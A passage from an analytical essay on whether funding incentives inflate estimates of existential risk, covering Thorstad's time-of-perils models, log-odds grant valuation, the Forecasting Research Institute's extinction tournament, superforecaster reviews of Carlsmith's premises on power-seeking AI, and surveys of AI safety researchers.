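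The width of the prior can decide which cause comes first. In the example below, the funder's prior is that a typical candidate for an existential threat has a risk of 1 in 100,000. The funder takes Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war, and assumes that the AI estimate is typically off by a factor of 100 and the nuclear estimate by a factor of about 3. The table applies Karnofsky's formula to the logarithms of the risks.

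| How far true risks typically vary from 1 in 100,000 | AI, estimated at 10% | Nuclear war, estimated at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 10 | 0.006% | 0.04% |
| By a factor of 100 | 0.1% | 0.08% |

Nuclear war ranks first if true risks are fairly similar, and AI ranks first if they vary more. These figures are medians, but the means give the same order in both rows. The funder cannot determine from evidence which row to use. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the estimates for lacking comparable cases, but that lack is just as much of a problem for the prior.

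One of titotal's commenters, Jim Buhler, raised a version of this difficulty. He would expect a new global health programme to be about as good as the others, because he has seen plenty of them. He saw no reason to expect work on existential risk to be about as good as global health, so he had nothing to shrink its estimate towards. Karnofsky accepted in 2011 that people can rarely justify a prior formally. He preferred to rely on intuition and say so, though he admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like.

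### Who applies a discount

GiveWell does apply such an adjustment, most visibly to programmes that give children pills against intestinal worms. A trial in Kenya found that treated children had about 10% higher incomes as adults. GiveWell had expected an effect of about 1%. It combined the two figures informally and settled on about 1.4%, so it counts only 13% of the measured effect. In Karnofsky's terms, the trial received about 4% of the weight and the prior the rest. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) cites the shortage of good evidence, the unclear mechanism and the surprising size of the effect. SoGive has since calculated its own adjustment.

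GiveWell doesn't claim to have solved the optimizer's curse. Salisbury, a researcher there, wrote that GiveWell mostly deals with it by adjusting the main inputs sceptically, and that it planned to do so more consistently.

titotal asked what discount would be right for an estimate with no trials behind it, if GiveWell divides by eight when it has one. The comparison can't supply a number, because GiveWell's prior comes from experience of what health programmes usually do for incomes. It does show how little weight a careful evaluator may give to a single surprising result, even when the result comes from an experiment.

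No longtermist funder is publicly known to apply a discount of this kind to its estimates of existential risk. titotal looked for one and found none, though he said he might have missed it. He also thought that people might be lowering their estimates out of modesty without saying so, but probably not by the right amount. The idea was known at Open Philanthropy, since Karnofsky went on to lead it and Muehlhauser worked there.

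Ben West, another commenter, suggested that Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification partly addresses this problem. A funder that reserves money for global health and animal welfare limits how much it can misspend because of a mistaken estimate of AI risk. But within the longtermist share, an inflated estimate for AI can still draw money away from pandemics or nuclear war.

A commenter also quoted Cotra's 2021 interview, in which she said that Open Philanthropy's global health staff used quantitative estimates far more than its longtermist staff. The longtermist staff spent much of their effort persuading people that neglected problems were worth working on at all. If they seldom wrote estimates down, they probably set any discount by judgement, and outsiders could not check its size.

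## Does a higher probability make a grant more valuable?

The incentive to overstate a risk exists only if funders value the same work more when the risk is larger. In the three-factor formula, a higher probability makes a grant more valuable by raising the problem's scale, but only if two other things stay fixed: the value of the future and the share of the risk the grant can remove. Both may depend on the probability. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, its future is probably short, so there is less to save. And if a catastrophe is almost certain, a grant may do little to prevent it.

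### A dangerous world has less future to save

David Thorstad, Carlsmith's most sceptical reviewer, made the argument about short futures in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He thinks pessimism usually weakens the case for work on existential risk. People often assume it strengthens the case, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord.

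The model has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing valuable happens after an extinction. The expected value of the future is then the sum of all the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

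If humanity gets through this century, it has the value of this century plus the same sum again, which comes to *v* ÷ *r*. A grant that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. The value of the grant is therefore:

*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of halving a risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% removes ten times as much risk as halving a risk of 2%, but the future it protects is a tenth as long, so the two are worth exactly the same.

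High estimates look worse if we compare grants that remove the same number of percentage points of risk, because removing a fixed amount *d* is worth *d* × *v* ÷ *r*, which falls as the risk rises. A defender of high estimates might prefer this comparison, since it may be harder to halve a large risk than a small one. The table gives both results, along with some variations that Thorstad tried.

| What the grant does | Value if the risk is 20% per century | Value if it is 2% |
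|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of this century's risk | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Removes one percentage point of this century's risk | 0.05*v* | 0.5*v* |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in every century | 0.56*v* | 5.6*v* |
| Removes a tenth of this century's risk, if the *n*th century is worth *n* times as much as this one | 0.5*v* | 5*v* |
| The same, if the *n*th century is worth *n*² times as much | 4.5*v* | 495*v* |

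Growth makes every grant more valuable, but it widens the lower estimate's advantage, because most of the value is in distant centuries that a high-risk world is unlikely to reach. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) finds a similar pattern with yearly risks. Permanently halving a yearly risk of 50% adds two years to humanity's life expectancy, while halving a risk of 1% adds a hundred.

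A higher estimate of risk does make a grant more valuable to a funder that cares only about people alive today. In Thorstad's model, removing a tenth of the risk is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20% or 2%, but this century's share of that value changes. At 20%, this century accounts for 0.02*v* and later centuries for 0.08*v*. At 2%, this century accounts for 0.002*v* and later centuries for 0.098*v*. The grant is therefore worth ten times as much at the higher estimate to a funder that counts only the current century. Existential-risk work can meet Linch's and SoGive's bars by saving present lives alone, so the incentive to give high estimates remains under those bars.

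### If the danger is temporary

Most people who give high estimates for this century don't expect the risk to stay the same in every later century. Many accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next period. Thorstad agrees that this hypothesis could make their argument work.

Suppose the risk is *r* this century and a much lower *q* in every century after that. Surviving this century now secures a future worth *v* ÷ *q* instead of *v* ÷ *r*, so removing a fraction *f* of the risk is worth:

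*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *q*

With *f* at 10% and *q* at 0.01%, this comes to 200*v* if the risk this century is 20% and 20*v* if it is 2%. The higher estimate makes the grant ten times as valuable, as the three-factor formula implies.

The result still depends on what the grant achieves. If it removes one percentage point, it is worth 100*v* at either level of risk.

| | Risk stays at *r* forever | Risk falls to *q* after this century |
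|---|---|---|
| Grant removes a fixed fraction of the risk | A higher estimate makes no difference | A higher estimate makes the grant more valuable |
| Grant removes a fixed number of percentage points | A higher estimate makes the grant less valuable | A higher estimate makes no difference |

For a funder that counts the whole future, a higher estimate makes a grant more valuable in only one of the four cases. 80,000 Hours's rubric measures solvability as a share of the problem, which corresponds to the top row. Using the rubric to argue that existential risk deserves more money than global health, because the risk is high and the far future matters, also requires the assumption in the right-hand column.

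### Will the danger pass?

The argument for the time of perils goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought humanity had gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to handle that power. Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice*. He calls the present situation unsustainable and expects the next few centuries to test whether humanity will act decisively to protect itself. He compares humanity to an adolescent who could still learn virtues such as prudence and patience.

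In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would grow much wiser, or how this would cut the risk far enough. The risk would have to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%. A country with 5% of the world's population might give existential risk a twentieth of the weight that a united humanity would, so unity, one of the virtues Ord names, would make the issue at most 20 times as important to that country's government. Democratic reforms might make governments more patient, but voters are likely to reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

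Economic growth can also make society safer. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on staying alive. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, built a growth model in which society divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety. Under a range of conditions, the best division makes existential risk rise for a while and then fall exponentially towards zero.

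Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but has two main doubts. First, consumption causes the risk in the model, as it does through carbon emissions, but pessimists mostly worry about AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from new technology. Research on safety can itself be dangerous there. Ord, for instance, opposes developing the means to deflect asteroids, because people could also use it to steer one towards Earth. Second, the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

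Settling other planets may not make humanity as safe as some people hope. Thorstad accepts that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars would be a poor defence against a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be far enough apart to contain a disaster, but building them would take many millennia.

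Thorstad set out his argument in a forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One commenter thought he underrated the protection nearby colonies could offer, because Mars would be full of airlocks and sensors, and its settlers would have warning if people on Earth began to die of a new disease. Thorstad replied that the pessimist's worst case is a virus that infects everyone before it causes symptoms, and that whoever could design it might also get it to Mars. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticised Thorstad's treatment of space but agreed that reducing one risk after another won't be enough without some game-changing development.

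Carl Shulman gave the broadest case for expecting safety. He thinks the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues that cheap detectors and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, local production would help economies recover from disruption, and aligned AI would block misaligned AI. AI systems could also enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. His argument would hold even if several of these developments failed, because it requires only a fair chance that civilisation reaches a safe and stable state, which he puts above 50%.

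Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument from AI because it raises too many questions for one article. This is a serious gap, since AI is the largest risk in Ord's table and the most common reason for expecting the danger to end. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines that argument and lists 18 premises that it may need. For example, aligned AI would have to be able to reduce the other risks and keep them low, and the long future that followed would have to be good. AI might instead make people richer without making them safer, or speed up the invention of more dangerous technologies. Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence in this version of the time of perils is reasonable, but it doesn't defend a figure for any premise and accepts that some of the 18 may be unnecessary.

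### How sure a funder has to be

Suppose a funder gives some probability, which need not be high, to a time of perils in which the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise expects the risk to stay where it is. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, averaged over these two possibilities.

| Probability that the risk falls to 0.01% | Value if this century's risk is 20% | Value if it is 2% |
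|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.3*v* | 0.12*v* |
| 1% | 2.1*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 50% | 100*v* | 10*v* |
| 100% | 200*v* | 20*v* |

At Shulman's 50%, the higher estimate makes the grant ten times as valuable, the same as if the funder were certain. At 1%, it still makes the grant seven times as valuable, but the funder would be basing nearly all of its case on a possibility it thinks is 99% likely to be false. Rethink Priorities warns that some people will find this fanatical.

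Thorstad acknowledges that even one chance in a million can be enough if the later risk is low enough. But he argues that a hypothesis this specific (that a risk which has recently grown will soon fall almost to zero and stay there forever) should start with a probability below one in a million unless someone gives a good argument for it. He also treats the credence as one of several discounts. Someone who starts by thinking that the best longtermist work is 10¹⁵ times as good as the alternatives, and gives the time of perils one chance in 100,000, is left with a factor of 10¹⁰. Doubts about moral theory and about whether the future will be good reduce it further. How much these discounts matter depends on the starting figure. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) mentions 10⁵² future people as an example, and a funder who accepts a number like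 that can apply many large discounts and still have a very large number left.

Commenters under Thorstad's post disputed his starting probability. One argued that if the risk was low for most of human history and is high now, then something unusual has already happened, and a permanently high risk would be at least as strange as a return to normal. Another replied that a steady trend, a slow oscillation or a rare sudden jump would each lead us to expect the risk to stay high. The first commenter partly agreed and said that such reasoning might support 90% to 99.9% confidence against the time of perils, which leaves it a probability of 10% to 0.1%, far above Thorstad's one in a million.

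The value of reducing risk today also depends on whether risk stays low in later centuries. Thorstad thinks that, setting AI aside, a low risk that occasionally rises is more plausible than one that stays low forever. Suppose that after this century the risk is usually 0.01%, but each century has a one in 100 chance of being as dangerous as this one, at 20%. The average risk per century is then about 0.21%, and the value of removing a tenth of today's risk falls from 200*v* to less than 10*v*.

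A different objection to Thorstad's model is that survival is evidence of safety. If a civilisation has lasted 79 centuries, its risk per century was probably low. A comment in the forum thread *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* suggests treating the level of risk as unknown and updating on survival. For example, suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be permanently 20% per century or permanently 0.01%. They would expect a risk of about 10% this century, but after ten centuries of survival, they would expect only about 2% in the next.

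This makes the future much longer on average, but it doesn't make the grant more valuable. Risk stays constant over time in each possible world, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* in both. A careless funder could multiply the average reduction in risk (about one percentage point) by the average value of surviving (about 5,000*v*) and get 50*v*, which is 500 times too high. A commenter under Thorstad's post described this mistake as combining the danger of worlds that are always vulnerable with the long future of worlds that never were. A grant has the large value only in worlds that are dangerous now and safe later.

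### If the danger lasts for centuries

So far the time of perils has lasted for one century. Thorstad's general formula allows it to last for *N* centuries, and the main part of the grant's value becomes:

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The new term is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, which shrinks quickly if the risk is high. In the table below, the figures for 20% come from Thorstad's paper, except in the first row, and the figures for 2% use the same formula. The grant again removes a tenth of this century's risk, and the later risk is 0.01%.

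| Length of the dangerous period | Value if the risk is 20% per century | Value if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 200*v* | 20*v* |
| 2 centuries | 160*v* | 20*v* |
| 5 centuries | 82*v* | 18*v* |
| 10 centuries | 27*v* | 17*v* |
| 20 centuries | 3*v* | 14*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 7*v* |

Once the period is longer than about 12 centuries, the lower estimate makes the grant more valuable. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

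If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, the grant is worth most when the risk per century is about 1 ÷ *N*. With three centuries of danger, raising the estimate strengthens the case for the grant up to about 33% and weakens it beyond that. With ten, the grant's value peaks at 10%, which is lower than Ord's 1 in 6. A pessimist who argues that high risk makes the grant more valuable therefore has to believe that the dangerous period will be short, as well as that the future after it will be safe.

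AI may meet this condition better than other threats. Another commenter under Thorstad's post called AI a one-off risk, because a superhuman AI, once built, will either destroy humanity or not, and a friendly one could then stop dangerous successors. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, by contrast, could threaten every generation that knows how to make them.

### If the catastrophe is nearly certain

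The share of the risk that a grant removes could also depend on the probability. Someone may have raised their estimate because the problem looks harder, and the same effort usually achieves less on a harder problem. In Carlsmith's argument, a person who becomes more confident that safe systems are much harder to build (premise 3) should probably expect less from each dollar spent on safety research. A person who only becomes more confident that advanced systems will be feasible (premise 1) has no such reason to expect less.

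An illustrative model shows how much this could matter. It assumes that a grant lowers the log-odds of a catastrophe by the same small amount whatever its probability, *p*. The log-odds are the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the grant reduces *p* by roughly that amount times *p*(1 − *p*). The table compares a shift of 0.1 with a grant that always removes a tenth of the risk.

| Stated risk | *p*(1 − *p*) | Percentage points removed by a log-odds shift of 0.1 | Percentage points removed by cutting the risk by a tenth |
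|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.065 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 0.13 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 35% | 0.23 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The two assumptions give similar values for a grant at low risks but very different ones at high risks. Under the log-odds model, a grant reduces the risk by less when the risk is 95% than when it is 7%. Kokotajlo's estimate of 65% would justify the same grant as an estimate of 35%, and anyone as pessimistic as Soares, at over 77%, could make the work look more valuable by lowering their estimate. These results assume that the danger ends after this century. If the risk stays the same forever, the value of a given shift in log-odds is proportional to 1 − *p*, so a higher estimate always makes the grant less valuable.

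No evidence shows that grants work this way. Howes wanted a scale for extinction risk on which each step would justify the same spending, and he considered log-odds. He concluded that he had no good case for using log-odds, and noted that statisticians use them largely because the mathematics is convenient. Still, the model captures the reasonable idea that money matters most when the outcome could go either way. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* applies a related idea to how good the future will be if humanity survives. It considers many copies of today's civilisation with slightly different starting conditions, and uses the share of surviving futures that flourish by default as a guide to tractability.

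The main weakness of the log-odds model is its assumption that a grant shifts the log-odds by a small, fixed amount. This rules out the possibility that a single discovery in a neglected field might greatly reduce the risk, even when disaster is nearly certain.

### Comparing one existential risk with another

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a budget among several independent threats. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, even though it adds eight times as many percentage points. Other things being equal, the threat that humanity is less likely to survive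 deserves more money.

If each dollar adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of survival, the stated probability has little influence on a grant's value for risks below about 10%. For example, if AI carries a 10% risk and engineered pandemics 3%, which are roughly Ord's figures, removing one percentage point from AI risk is worth only about 8% more than removing one from pandemic risk. 80,000 Hours's rubric gives the bigger risk a large advantage because it assumes that a dollar removes the same share of each risk.

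In this kind of comparison, the grant against the bigger risk is also worth more under the log-odds model. Suppose the risk from pandemics is 3% and a grant lowers the log-odds of either catastrophe by 0.1. If the risk from AI is 35%, the AI grant adds 2.2 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, 12 times as much as the pandemic grant. If the risk from AI is 95%, both grants are worth less. The AI grant then adds less than half a percentage point, but that is 32 times as much as the pandemic grant, because saving humanity from pandemics achieves little if AI is likely to destroy it anyway.

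Elga and colleagues also tested whether people follow the best strategy. In their first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three threats, several times. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. They responded much better to differences in how far money could reduce each risk. The participants were online volunteers who were given the probabilities and had no cause of their own, so the result is weak evidence about professional funders. It does suggest that people don't automatically give more money to a threat because its probability is high.

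### What a funder has to assume

How much an advocate gains from a higher estimate depends on which budget the money comes from. Within a budget reserved for existential risk, work on any cause would protect the same future, so Thorstad's argument about the length of that future doesn't affect the ranking. To rank a likelier risk higher, the funder only has to assume that a dollar removes a similar proportion of a large risk as of a small one. That is a guess about how solvable the problems are, and a funder should doubt it whenever an estimate has risen because the problem looks harder.

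A funder needs more than a higher estimate to justify moving money from global health to existential risk. If its case rests on people alive today, the same assumption about proportions is enough. If its case rests on future generations, it also needs a reasonable credence that the danger will end within a few centuries and that lasting safety will follow. In either case, the estimate must be low enough that the work could still change the outcome. An advocate who persuades such a funder to raise its estimate from 1% to 10% has a good claim to more money, but one who persuades it to go from 50% to 95% may have shown that the money would do more good elsewhere.

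## Do people in the funded field give higher estimates?

People who work on a risk usually give it a higher probability than people who don't, often much higher. This difference alone doesn't show that grants have raised their estimates. Suppose AI safety researchers put the risk from AI at 10% and other well-informed people put it at 1%. That gap could exist because the researchers inflate their numbers to attract money, because they joined the field already worried, or because they know more about AI.

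Other evidence could help separate these explanations. If money is responsible, the gap should be widest for the risks that longtermists fund most generously. If the researchers know more, they should be able to persuade outsiders who hear their arguments and should be better at forecasting AI progress over the next few years. If the field attracts worriers, its members should give high estimates for other dangers too.

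### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-stage forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team for further debate, and the members submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

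Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the usual way, so for questions about the years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting what the other participants will say. It also gave prizes for good explanations. As the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded something other than a forecast of extinction. The organisers had good reason to do this, but it meant that a participant could inflate a long-range estimate without losing prize money.

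The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the comments under it, and a summary of the AI results by the institute and Rose Hadshar. Catastrophe means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
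|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

Specialists in each subject supplied the expert figures for AI and nuclear war, so the two sets of figures come from different people. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

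### AI compared with nuclear war

Longtermists have spent far more on AI than on nuclear war, so a funding effect should be stronger for AI.

Measured as a ratio, the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates is almost the same for AI as for nuclear war. The institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as a critic would expect, but it measured the gap in percentage points, which are bound to be larger for a risk that everyone rates higher. The ratio is what matters on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic rubric, where replacing the experts' figures with the superforecasters' would lower AI's score by 1.8 points and nuclear war's by 1.7. Both groups put extinction from AI at a little over five times extinction from nuclear war, so a funder who cares only about that comparison has little need to decide which group to believe.

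Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that the differences between participants reflect a general tendency to worry rather than something specific to AI grants.

Nuclear war is an imperfect comparison, though. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Nuclear specialists with ties to the movement might also hope for longtermist money, or might have picked up its general view of the future. Meetup attendance is also weak evidence of who pays someone's salary.

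The pattern is different if we compare the superforecasters with Toby Ord.

| Risk | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Natural disasters | 0.0043% | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |

Here the gap is very large for AI and engineered pandemics, the two risks that longtermist funders have favoured, and small for the others. That looks more like a funding effect, but the beliefs could have led to the funding, because people who think these two risks are the greatest dangers will naturally fund work on them. Ord's broader definition of a catastrophe also probably raises his figure for AI more than his figure for asteroids. He is also only one person, so I'd put more weight on the medians.

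The institute left the pathogen questions out of the main tournament because its funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information. It asked those questions in a separate survey, so the superforecasters' figure did not go through the tournament's rounds of argument.

### A disagreement about speed

The two groups differ most, proportionally, about the near future. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The ratio is 37 for extinction by 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and eight for extinction by 2100.

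After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because only 23 AI experts answered and the question didn't specify AI as the cause. Still, the apparent 200-fold gap between the groups shrank to a little over twofold for 2200, so much of their dispute seems to be about how quickly AI could become lethal.

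An advocate could therefore exaggerate speed too, since a funder may pay more for work on an urgent problem. But events can test claims about speed sooner than they can test the rest of the disagreement.

### Why months of debate changed few minds

The experts had a good opportunity to share any knowledge behind their higher estimates. Participants had four months and could earn money by persuading others, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

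The debate was worse than the design suggests. Some participants described long waits for replies, hastily written notes, and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. One said their group hardly argued at all. About half of the experts dropped out (51%, against 19% of the superforecasters), and those who stayed may have been unusual. One commenter suspected that an AI expert willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is probably more open to strange ideas than most. If so, the experts' median could be higher than their profession's, even if nobody in the profession had ever received a grant. So I don't think we can learn much from the failure to persuade about whether the experts had good arguments.

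Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

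This is the closest the tournament comes to evidence of inflated estimates, because the high numbers appear where accuracy is hardest to check. But we would also see this if the worried participants sincerely believed that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes very powerful. Anyone whose colleagues are mostly worried could easily overestimate other people's concern, with or without a grant.

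Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers, tended to give lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in these scores came from predicting one another, which is easier in a small community that often discusses forecasts, so it isn't strong evidence that low estimates are correct.

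Low estimates did not make the superforecasters oppose work on AI, either. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, where superforecasters put nuclear war first after the tournament. If superforecasters would favor AI for extra funding despite a median estimate of 0.38%, applicants may have less need to exaggerate than the arithmetic of scale suggests.

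Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament specifically. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, and in 2023 it gave the organisers a $75,000 award for what it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The institute had published estimates well below those of its new funder's circle, and the funder rewarded it. An earlier report on reciprocal scoring, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), received money from members of Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to give away part of what they earn from their businesses.

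### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

A project on Joseph Carlsmith's report shows more clearly where outsiders disagree with the field. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, collected their reviews and probabilities for his six premises. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the cost after FTX collapsed. The forecasters worked alone at first and later questioned one another on a shared platform. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

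| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
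| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology itself. Multiplying the figures for the first three premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. Multiplying those for the last three gives 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They thought people would probably build the technology and struggle to make it safe, but would stop the resulting failures before losing control for good.

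Someone who wanted grants for technical safety research would gain most from exaggerating how hard it is to make AI safe. But the outsiders gave a higher number than Carlsmith on that premise, so his higher total didn't come from an unusually bleak view of the technical problem. Carlsmith worked for a funder and wasn't applying for a grant, so this comparison doesn't test what applicants do.

The outsiders' estimate is lower, but how much lower depends on how it is calculated. Multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for the separate premises gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct answer. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, which he considered largely a question of ethics. Using his 95% for that premise raises the product to 0.5%. The superforecasters also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%,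 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This is less than half of Beckstead's 15% and slightly below his 7% threshold for a major rethink.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little. He said the written arguments hadn't moved him, and that he had already assumed many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. But he accepted that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried.

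### Surveys of people in the field

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gives the answers of the 44 who replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The breakdown by employer comes from his comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*.

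| Respondents | Too little safety research: mean (median) | AI doesn't do what was intended: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% (80%) | 80% (70%) |
| Other stated employers (22 people) | 19% (10%) | 28% (26%) |
| Everyone (44 people) | 30% (20%) | 40% (30%) |

MIRI depends on donors who believe that AI is very dangerous, so its staff's high estimates fit the theory that money raises estimates. Selection would explain them equally well, because MIRI was known for its pessimism and few optimists would have applied to work there. Respondents from OpenAI, a company that profits from AI, gave a mean of 21% and a median of 26% on the question about AI not doing what was intended. Those figures are close to the ones for the other non-MIRI respondents. However, Bensinger had asked only for staff who worked on long-term questions, and they may not have shared their employer's outlook.

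The four respondents from Open Philanthropy answered the same question with 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. They gave out grants and did not need to win any, so an applicant's incentive to exaggerate can't explain why three of the four were above the field's median. Employees of a funder may still want to believe that their programme matters, though. Those three answers are also much higher than their colleague Carlsmith's 5% from the same year, partly because he estimated only one kind of catastrophe and stopped at 2070.

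If people exaggerate their estimates for money, they should do so less when they answer anonymously. Bensinger removed names from his results, yet the estimates were higher than most of those published by people in the same circle. One researcher who discussed the survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% in an anonymous questionnaire, expecting reputable colleagues to say 10%. The fear of sounding like a crank may therefore lower public estimates, even if the hope of a grant raises them.

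But other anonymous surveys gave lower numbers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, including some at Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. They gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and a median of 5% for one in the following 50 years. Of the respondents who named an employer, only one worked at MIRI. Respondents chose from a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought might have encouraged low answers. Neither survey collected both a public and a private estimate from the same people, so they can't settle whether the two differ.

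Like the most worried participants in the tournament, Bensinger overestimated how worried other people were. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from failed safety research above 10%. In his survey, 58% of respondents did, counting both technical and strategy researchers.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Most machine-learning researchers have no longtermist grant, so they make a useful comparison. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them three times since 2016, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Half of them gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median of 5% is half of Clarke and colleagues' median for the field. That gap is much smaller than the one between experts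 and superforecasters.

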